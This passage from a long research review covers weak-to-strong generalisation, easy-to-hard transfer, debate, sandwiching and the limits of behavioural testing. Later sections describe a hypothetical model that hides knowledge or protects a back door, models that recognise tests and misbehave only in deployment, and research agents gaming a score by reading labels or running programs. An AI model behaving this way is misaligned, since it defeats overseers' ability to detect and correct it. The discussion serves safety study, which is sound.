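Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the results. The table shows how closely these difficulties matched some human measures, where 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse ranking.

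| Benchmark | Human measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | Answer length | −0.28 |

The two values at the top are the highest that Kordi and colleagues found. They conclude that human measures of difficulty are a poor tool for studying language models. Alignment research still has to consider human difficulty, because it determines which questions people can label correctly. If difficulty for people and for models is only loosely related, a set of questions that people find easy will include many that models find hard. A model trained on that set will practise on questions across much of its own range of difficulty. This would help a human supervisor only while the questions people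 can label still include some of the hardest for models.

### From school science to college science

Hase and colleagues tested a model on hard questions under three conditions: with no examples, with easy examples and with hard examples. Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, now long out of date, and in the main experiments it saw only eight or ten examples, placed in the prompt. They measured the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

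SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

If a model scores 50% on a set of hard test questions with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard examples, SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 80%. Unlike PGR, SGR starts from the strong model's own score without supervision, so it accounts for how much the model could already do.

SGR was between 70% and 100% on every measure in the main experiments. The table gives one measure for each dataset.

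| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| MMLU, science and computing | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| GSM8K, word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
| StrategyQA, trivia | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |

Only the ARC result is precise. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but the p-values for MMLU and StrategyQA are about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other datasets had only a few hundred hard questions each, and SGR, like PGR, is unstable when the gap is small.

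Another problem is that the GSM8K figure may overstate transfer from easy to hard problems. Across all difficulties, the model solved 4.8% of problems without worked examples and 56% with eight, so it clearly had much more ability than it showed without examples. Examples of almost any difficulty might have drawn out that ability, which would produce a high SGR without much transfer.

The researchers checked whether examples only teach the model the format of the answer. They wrote trivial questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA and used them as examples. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on how hard the examples were, so format was not the whole explanation. They think easy examples draw out knowledge the model learned in pretraining, in a way that barely depends on difficulty. This is plausible, since ten high-school questions can't teach a model college chemistry.

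They also compared the two options open to the physics teacher's developer, which were to train on easy questions or on hard ones. On MMLU, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations and gave hard questions twice the labelling error rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did. A supervisor who makes many mistakes on hard questions may therefore do better to train only on easy ones.

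Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty widened. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Even 57% is a lot for third-grade examples, but the drop suggests that very little could transfer across a large enough gap.

### Easy chess puzzles and hard ones

Burns and colleagues found such a gap in chess. Their puzzles came from a website that rates puzzles and players by the Elo system, in which a puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it. They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300, usually with 50,000 puzzles. They then tested the models on all puzzles and separately on those rated 2000 or more.

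Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy but left accuracy on the hard puzzles unchanged or slightly lower. An average can hide this when hard puzzles are rare. For example, if a test has 900 ordinary puzzles and 100 hard ones, and accuracy rises from 40% to 55% on the ordinary puzzles but falls from 20% to 19% on the hard ones, the average still rises from 38% to 51.4%.

Hase and colleagues scored their models only on hard questions, so averaging does not explain why their result was so much better. Distance in difficulty probably explains part of the difference. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1200 has about a 1% chance of solving a puzzle rated 2000. The chess models did improve at more moderate distances, often on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher. Transfer therefore faded with distance in both studies, but the distances cannot be compared directly because Elo points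 do not convert into school grades.

The form of training may matter too. Ten examples in a prompt show a model the task without changing its weights, whereas fine-tuning on 50,000 easy puzzles changes the weights and may push the model towards moves that suit easy positions, even where it would previously have chosen better ones. Testing this would require giving the chess model ten easy puzzles in its prompt, or fine-tuning the science model on thousands of easy questions.

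### Training an evaluator on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained a model to judge answers as well as one to write them. They used MATH, whose competition problems come in five levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and 4–5 as hard. The method has four steps:

1. Train a generator, the model that writes solutions, on worked solutions to easy problems.
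2. Train an evaluator, a kind of reward model, on right and wrong solutions to easy problems. It learns to estimate whether each step is correct, whether the final answer is correct, or both.
3. Have the generator write many solutions to a hard problem, without giving either model the correct answer.
4. Use the evaluator's scores to choose an answer, or as rewards in further training of the generator.

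The researchers mostly chose answers by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose six of ten solutions give the answer 12 and four give 15. An ordinary majority vote picks 12. If the evaluator gives each of the six a score of 0.2 and each of the four a score of 0.7, the totals are 1.2 and 2.8, so weighted voting picks 15.

Weighted voting consistently did better than majority voting, especially on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a generator with 34 billion weights reached 52.5% on a test of 500 problems from all five levels. With generators of the same size trained on easy problems, majority voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46%.

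The researchers repeated the selection test on programming problems, training both models only on introductory problems. On interview-level problems, the larger model's strict accuracy was 3.3% with a single attempt and 10.7% when the evaluator chose among 16. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on about 18% of these problems, so the evaluator chose a correct program in somewhat more than half of the cases where one existed. On 100 competition problems, accuracy rose only from 0% to 3%; the evaluator can't select a correct program if the generator doesn't write one.

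Reinforcement learning with the evaluator's scores produced the paper's most quoted result. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 34.0% on the 500 problems, above the previous best of 33.0% for a comparable model trained on all difficulty levels. But most of the improvement came from easy problems. The table covers two sets of training solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems.

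| Training solutions | Stage | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% (32) |
| PRM800K | After | 45.4% | 14.9% (39) |
| MetaMath | Before | 44.1% | 14.9% (39) |
| MetaMath | After | 53.8% | 16.0% (42) |

Gains of seven and three problems are too small to support a strong conclusion. With MetaMath, another form of reinforcement learning that used only easy problems also reached 16.0%, so practising on hard ones with the evaluator's scores made no visible difference. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on a separate set of problems from all five levels, so correct answers to some hard problems influenced the training.

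They argue that the evaluator succeeds because checking a solution is easier than producing one. A hard problem often consists of many steps that are no harder than those in an easy problem, and a mistake in algebra looks much the same in both. The generator has to find the right sequence of steps, while the evaluator only has to notice a bad step. Even evaluators trained only on final answers seemed to learn to spot bad steps, since their judgements agreed more closely with those of an evaluator trained on individual steps than with the correctness of the final answers.

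Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do, but their results for generators make this less clear. With PRM800K solutions, a generator trained on easy problems solved 12.2% of the hard ones, while one trained on hard problems solved 13.0% and one trained on both solved 9.9%. So generators also lost little when they weren't trained on hard problems, though none solved many of them. The study gives good evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems is useful on harder ones, but weaker evidence that it transfers further than a generator. The explanation also depends on being able to check a solution step by step, which is easier for a proof than for a business plan.

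### Limited transfer in newer tests

Kordi and colleagues challenge these optimistic results. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups by difficulty for models, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion weights.

Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. The gains shrank with distance, and sometimes the model did worse than before fine-tuning. A Qwen model trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions improved on other easy groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also poor, and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones.

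Some of these results may show that fine-tuning had little effect in general. The models were already instruction-tuned, and the training groups were small, from about 76 questions to about 1,200. On ARC, almost no training group improved results on any other. When training on easy examples doesn't raise a score, that is a failure of easy-to-hard generalisation only if training on harder examples would have raised it. SGR therefore includes the score after training on hard examples. This objection does not explain the many cases in which training on a nearby group helped and training on a distant one didn't.

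The training method may explain some of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on labelled answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the hard tasks, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO did best, though accuracy still fell as complexity rose. But Hase and colleagues got high SGR from supervised fine-tuning on three of their four datasets, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. Their use of human difficulty, which mixes questions that models find easy and hard, probably explains the rest of the disagreement.

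Hard questions can also differ from easy ones in ways other than difficulty. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise true statements, using only claims that one number is larger than another. They then used the probe and several methods that need no labels to judge harder material. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

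The probe did best at detecting malicious computer commands. With the larger model, it had an 87% chance of correctly ranking a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. With the smaller model, this fell to 67%. On public statements checked for accuracy, the probe's predictions matched a statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. Most of the methods also lost more than 10 percentage points on mathematics when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions. Training on comparisons of two numbers can't teach a model to ignore political leaning or a character's opinion, because the comparisons involve neither.

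### Hard questions the model has already seen

The pretraining data may have included test questions and their answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 hard questions but recalls them only after some examples show it what kind of reply to give. Easy and hard examples would then both raise its score by 30 points, and SGR would be 100% without any generalisation. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out. Qwen-72B, one of their comparison models, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning.

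Memorised answers could also make transfer look too weak, because they raise the score before training and leave less room to improve. Kordi and colleagues could not rule out such overlap either, though they hope that comparing groups within a benchmark reduces its effect. Hase and colleagues suggest testing on private questions or questions written after the model's pretraining ended.

Another solution is to generate new questions. For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that produce mathematics problems and calculate the answers. (This is a different Sun from the one who trained evaluators.) Each program has a setting for complexity, such as the number of letters to arrange or corners of a polygon. A model might train on counting the rectangles inside an octagon, then be tested on the same question about a twelve-sided polygon. The researchers trained Qwen models by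 reinforcement learning on problems below a complexity cut-off and tested them on problems above it. They chose the cut-off so that, before reinforcement learning, the model solved fewer than half of the training problems, which left room for improvement.

Training clearly helped on problems of medium complexity but helped little on the most complex ones. This result is the best evidence here that easy-to-hard transfer is real, because the models are very unlikely to have memorised answers to randomly generated problems. It also supports the finding that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grows. The trained models were small, and the gains may well extend to harder problems in today's leading systems.

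A model may still be able to solve generated problems with textbook methods, such as those for factorising a polynomial or finding a greatest common factor. *OMEGA* therefore includes test problems that require a different approach from the training problems. In one pair, a model can solve the training problem by listing every case, but the test problem calls for counting a larger set of arrangements and subtracting the invalid ones. Training brought little or no improvement on problems of this kind.

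## From small teacher models to human supervisors

Burns and colleagues propose that people use weak-to-strong training, alongside other methods, to align the first model that can do alignment research by itself. That model would then work out how to align far more capable ones, so people would not have to supervise arbitrarily capable systems themselves. The gap between the human supervisors and the first model would be moderate, perhaps a factor of 10,000 in effective computing power, while the widest gap between teacher and student in the experiments was a factor of about ten million. The comparison is reassuring only if human judgement can be measured on the same scale as small language models, and nobody knows where it would fall on that scale.

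The plan also assumes that researchers will have enough time to finish this work between the arrival of moderately superhuman models and that of much more capable ones. It further assumes that people can align moderately superhuman models without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. Training models on weak labels can't test either assumption.

Experiments provide more evidence about the supervision itself. Take the task of judging whether a program is safe to run, one of the abilities Burns and colleagues most want to elicit. Security engineers label thousands of programs, making some mistakes, and fine-tune a model on the labels. Students usually outperformed small teacher models, but to expect the same here, the engineers must also believe that:

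- the model already has the concept of a safe program that they have in mind
- their own mistakes are about as hard to copy as a small model's
- the model isn't trying to mislead them
- a training method that scored well on questions with known answers will also work on programs they can't check
- the model's verdicts will stay accurate when they train an assistant to win its approval

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

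In the main experiments, the weak labels often only had to draw out a skill that people had already demonstrated in the pretraining data. But no textbook or forum describes a type of security flaw that no engineer has noticed. A model might still have learned to recognise such a flaw, for example through reinforcement learning, but Burns and colleagues expect this kind of knowledge to be harder to draw out.

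They reply with the image test, in which the students had never seen a class label but still recovered about half of the gap. Weak labels can therefore elicit a distinction that the student had not been shown during pretraining.

However, pictures of the same kind of object tend to look alike, so a network that groups similar pictures needs little else to classify them. Unsafe programs may have less in common, since one might reveal a password through an error message and another through the time it takes to respond. People can also recognise the image classes in the test, so the knowledge it used was unlabelled but not beyond human ability.

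On the chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. The answers were probably less directly available from pretraining than the answers to the language tasks. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, but the moves those players made were not always the best ones. The result is only weak evidence that less familiar knowledge is harder to elicit, because chess also differs from the language tasks in other ways, such as requiring students to produce a move instead of answering yes or no.

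Burns and colleagues assume that future models will have some concept, such as honesty, that extends to unfamiliar cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. But a model that can detect the flaw might have learned, alongside "safe", a slightly different concept such as "would pass a security review". When the reviewers are right, the two concepts give the same answer, so labels can't separate them. To separate them, an experiment needs cases that the supervisors get wrong and somebody else can judge.

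### People in the supervisor's place

Sandwiching experiments, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, create such cases with people. Non-experts supervise a model on a task they can't do reliably, and experts who took no part in the supervision provide the standard for judging the result. The name comes from the model's ability, which is between that of the two groups.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise systems more capable than they are. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simple one in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They asked non-experts to answer hard questions with the help of a language model they could talk to. On two sets of questions, the pairs did better than either the people or the model alone.

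In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. A person and a model can do better together than either would alone in this way, even if the person never catches a mistake. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

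For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly on its own, and the researchers told them that the model was usually correct. People scored 55% without help and 71% after talking to the model, compared with 75% for the model alone. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. But judging by the percentages, they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly.

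Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people better at catching the model's mistakes but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Weak-to-strong experiments leave out errors that supervisors pick up from the model they supervise. A small teacher labels each question without seeing the student's answers. Human supervisors who ask the model for help may adopt its mistakes, and fine-tuning the model on their labels would then reinforce those mistakes. The confidence loss wouldn't help, because the supervisor and the student would agree on the wrong answer.

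*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a task closer to the engineers' problem. Non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, although they can't fully specify what they want or check the result. The goal is to get as close as possible to the results of expert supervision.

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models as judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

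| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The researchers balanced the human group so that about half held a false belief about the topic, but most models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. The researchers therefore instructed half of the model judges to hold a false belief too, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%, similar to the improvement in the human group, but left Claude Sonnet 4's at about 51%. Whether a model is a good substitute for a human judge seems to depend on the model.

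*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people with models that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. With debate, the models judged 78.5% of claims correctly and the people 70.1%, so even models designed to resemble people did not reproduce their accuracy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to weak AI judges. It also cites earlier work on four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system became stronger.

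Debate helped people, but their labels were still poor. The percentages in Carro and colleagues' main human experiment imply 92 judges, too few to distinguish their 57.6% accuracy from guessing. Another group improved from 52% to 63% accuracy after reading the debates, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Across both groups, individual judgements were right 61% of the time and majority votes 62.5%, so people's errors did not seem to cancel out much. When people rated their confidence at 75 out of 100 or higher, they were right 74% of the time.

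These figures suggest a direct test of the analogy. Burns and colleagues found that discarding less confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate. If small teachers are good stand-ins for people, discarding less confident labels should also help a strong model that learns from these human judgements. Burns and colleagues also propose having schoolchildren of about eight supervise the strongest available models, to see whether the results resemble those with small teachers.

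Such a test would also address the objection that future models will imitate people more easily than today's students imitate small models. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial, nearly all of the improvement disappeared. If a strong model copied the schoolchildren's mistakes much more readily than it copied a small model's, results with small teachers would be a poor guide to human supervision.

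### A model that hides what it knows

Burns and colleagues assume that base models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not try to deceive their trainers. They hope to elicit a base model's abilities and use them to build an aligned system, which may then act as an agent. They say that such assumptions may not hold and need testing. The assumption about goals is plausible for today's base models, which have learned only to continue text.

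Their experiments measure how much of the students' ability appears when nothing suggests that the students are hiding it. Suppose instead that a model acts to keep a back door in the company's software. It correctly judges every program the engineers can check, so it gets a perfect score on the programs with known answers. But it also approves the back door, which the engineers can't recognise. Training on the engineers' labels doesn't correct this, because they label the back door as safe too.

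A model might also hold back during every training run, including the one on correct labels. The strong ceiling would then be too low and PGR too high, just as when researchers train the ceiling model carelessly. But better training methods might not reveal this problem, because the model could resist them too.

Researchers could build a simple version of this problem by training a strong model to approve a particular kind of flaw that a small teacher also misses, then testing whether weak-to-strong training restores the right judgement. If it didn't, the method would have failed to remove even a crude form of concealment. Success would be weaker evidence, because a capable model that chose its own deception could behave differently from one trained to make one kind of mistake.

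The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that trained agents can pursue goals their developers did not intend. They don't contradict the assumption, because they were not base models. A company that relied on the assumption would need to elicit the model's judgement before training it to act as an agent, then check that this training had not changed that judgement.

### Nine agents searching for a method

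Researchers usually choose between weak-to-strong methods by scoring them against correct answers, but the engineers would have to trust the chosen method on programs for which no such answers exist. Wen and colleagues ran the most thorough search of this kind, in which AI agents looked for better methods.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had their own workspace and access to a shared forum, a code store and a server that returned the PGR of submitted predictions. The student, a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters, had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Its teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters.

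Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. In a comparison run without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. They also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, partly because it stopped them from running a small test of an idea before committing to full training.

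The agents raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding, which the agents hadn't used in their search. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

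The researchers kept the methods fixed in these tests but allowed changes to settings such as the learning rate. The results are good evidence that the best method was not specific to one dataset. But all three tasks had correct answers, and success varied a good deal even among them.

Anthropic's summary says that the later trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used the agents' most effective method. According to the full report by Wen and colleagues, however, it used a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. This method improved accuracy on Anthropic's data by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the most effective method, which scored 0.97, would have worked.

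The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each question and combines its label with the strong model's own initial preference. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 60% of the time on such questions, while the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that A is better is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

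The student now trains mostly towards B. But if the strong model has no preference and gives A a 50% chance, the result is 60%, which is just the teacher's reliability. On Anthropic's data, the model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit clearer preferences because they asked only for a single letter, A or B, without any reasoning first. So even with a model already on the market, the researchers couldn't assume that the judgement they wanted would be easy to elicit.

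The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked, when they were supposed to predict this.
- Some trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
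- Some changed one answer at a time and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct labels.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the gaming only at a very strict limit of about ten over hundreds of hours.

Trying many methods and reporting the best score inflates the result, even when the agents don't cheat. If agents try 200 methods that all have a true PGR of 0.50, and chance typically moves each measurement by 0.05, the best will appear to score about 0.64. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high for this reason, since the agents could check their results against the test answers as often as they liked. This effect can't explain the 0.94 on mathematics, because the agents had not searched on that task.

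Testing on new data doesn't catch every shortcut, though. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also did well on test data from different sources, because that data had the same patterns. The researchers could recognise these shortcuts by reading the agents' methods, but they expect future methods to be harder to understand. The engineers would then have neither correct answers nor a readable method to rely on.

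Wen and colleagues hope that a method that works across many checkable tasks could also train models to judge tasks that are hard to check. Success on more varied tasks would strengthen the case for this. But checkable tasks may share some feature that hard-to-check tasks lack, and success on any number of checkable tasks wouldn't reveal this.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted. This brings the work closer to alignment, but the agents still have a score to pursue, and Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

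### Labels for unfamiliar data

Engineers who know today's programs will eventually have to label kinds of programs they have never seen. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* compares this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. The researchers trained a teacher model on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted versions for a stronger student. The student had outperformed its teacher on ordinary photographs, but plain weak-to-strong training left it less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

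The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples that all the teachers label the same way. It then learns from the remaining examples, adjusting how much weight it gives each teacher as it goes. In most cases, the most accurate teacher ended up with the most weight, although the student was never told which one that was. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN did 33% to 57% better than the best alternative, depending on the type of task.

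RAVEN could help the engineers if some of them understood the new programs better than others. But it first trains the student on labels that the engineers agree on, including any they all get wrong.

The student may also encounter unfamiliar data after training. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak preference labels from one dataset, then tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality (helpfulness or harmlessness). The teachers were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, and the students had 8 billion.

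Success on the original dataset often did not carry over to new ones. One Qwen student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5% on its original harmlessness dataset, which must be so high because the gap between its teacher and the ceiling was tiny. On another harmlessness dataset, its net score was −0.39 percentage points. The net score is the student's accuracy on the new dataset minus its teacher's, with a further deduction if the student did worse than its teacher on the original dataset.

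Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning replaces broadly useful features from pretraining with features specific to one dataset. They therefore added a training penalty when a student's internal values moved too far from those of the pretrained model. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained this way scored slightly above its teacher on the original dataset and 2.61 points below it on a new one. A company that tested only on familiar programs could therefore overestimate what its weak labels had achieved.

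### Training against the model's verdicts

The engineers' last step is to use the model's verdicts as rewards for an assistant that writes code. Burns and colleagues did not study this step. They assume either that the elicited judgement can be made robust enough, or that alignment will require so little training against it that its weaknesses won't matter.

High accuracy alone does not make a model's judgements robust. Suppose the model is right about 98 of every 100 programs and confidently approves the other two, which contain a hidden flaw. If the assistant writes 100 programs and the company rewards the one with the highest score, that program may well be one of the two flawed ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant write more programs like it, so a mistake the model makes on 2% of ordinary programs could affect a much larger share of the programs the assistant writes after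 training.

*Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems* (2024) used reinforcement learning with a weakly supervised reward model to train a system to extract causes and effects from text. The researchers trained a classifier on a small part of their data and used it to label the rest. They kept the more confident labels and trained a new reward model on these and the original examples. The system trained with this reward model performed competitively with one whose reward model had learned from all the correct labels.

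This is encouraging, but the setup is not close to the engineers' situation. The weak and final reward models were the same kind of network, so "weak" meant the first had seen less correct data, not that it differed in ability. Extracting causes from a text also gives a system far fewer ways to exploit its reward model than writing software does.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used preferences from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to train one with 7 billion to write replies. RAVEN again improved the result, according to comparisons by GPT-4o. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences between replies without a separate reward model. The replies are usually collected in advance, so the student can't keep searching for new ones that its supervisor would wrongly prefer. This makes it a milder test than reinforcement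 learning.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with a weaker language model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training through debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. The judges in these experiments were not strong models that had learned from weak labels, so the results don't show how well such a model would resist exploitation. They do suggest measuring the true quality of the assistant's work throughout training, because the judge's score can keep rising after the work has stopped improving.

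Burns and colleagues also consider a more cautious use, in which people consult the model on particular questions without training another system on its answers. An engineer could ask the model whether a program finished by an assistant is safe, which gives the assistant less opportunity to learn the model's mistakes. But if the engineer sends every rejected program back to the assistant until the model approves one, the repeated attempts again become a search for programs the model wrongly approves.

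## Behaviour compared with direct study of latent capabilities

A company that wants to rely on a model's verdicts about code can test them or look inside the network for information they leave out. The case for looking inside depends on how much testing can prove.

### What success and failure prove

A single success can prove that a capability exists if luck can't explain it. A correct answer to a yes/no question proves very little, because a guess is right half the time, but nobody writes a working hundred-line program by guessing.

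A failure proves much less, because the tester may have elicited the capability badly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained Llama 3 models with a carefully optimised prompt, and they often did no better than guessing on tasks such as checking solutions to maths problems and recognising popular misconceptions. After training on labels they had generated themselves, the models reached 77% accuracy on the maths task and 91% on misconceptions. No outside answers went into those labels, so the training can hardly have taught the models mathematics, yet a tester who had tried only the prompt would have concluded that they lacked the ability.

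If a model still fails after training on many correct examples, there is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model may perform below its ability in tests.

Claims about an agent's behaviour have the same asymmetry. Seeing an agent steal once proves that it will steal in some circumstances, but watching it behave honestly for any length of time can't prove that it never will.

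### Two policies with the same record

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people can see only through a camera. The system has to report whether the diamond is safe. Its policy could be to report what has happened to the diamond, or to act as a human simulator and report what people would conclude from the evidence they can see.

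| Situation | What people conclude | Policy A reports | Policy B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the tests include only the first three situations, both policies get a perfect score. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Here every result is certain under either policy, so a tester who starts with even odds still has even odds after ten million tests.

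*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two hypotheses about a system's alignment as behaviourally equivalent under a set of tests if each possible result has the same probability under both. Such hypotheses may still predict different conduct outside those tests.

If the testers staged a perfect fake themselves, they would know the right answer and could expose a system that reports what the camera seems to show. But a system that reports what the testers would conclude from everything they know would still pass. Better tests rule out more policies, but testers can't stage a trick that none of them has thought of.

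### What a clean record rules out

Testers can still put a number on what a clean record means. If a system fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For all but small n, the solution is about 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
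|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

For simulated worlds, n is the number of worlds, not the number of actions. Ten towns without a collapse are therefore compatible with a collapse rate as high as 26%. For a single town, such as the published run in which the Claude agents committed no crimes, the limit is 95%.

The bound also holds only if testers notice every failure and the tests contain the same mix of situations as deployment. A million vault tests without fake footage cannot show how often the model fails when the footage is fake. Even tests that closely copy real use can break the second condition if the model recognises them as tests.

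### Models that recognise tests

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. It never mistakes real use for a test, but it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it therefore behaves as it would in deployment in only about 100. The chance that it misbehaves in none of those 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If it recognises 99% of tests, only about ten are informative, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour rises to 82%. In both cases, testers who saw none in the 1,000 tests would calculate an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of misbehaviour, far below the true rate of 2%.

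Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked them which were which. For a randomly chosen test and real interaction, the weakest models had a 76% chance of rating the test as more test-like, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an 89% chance. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

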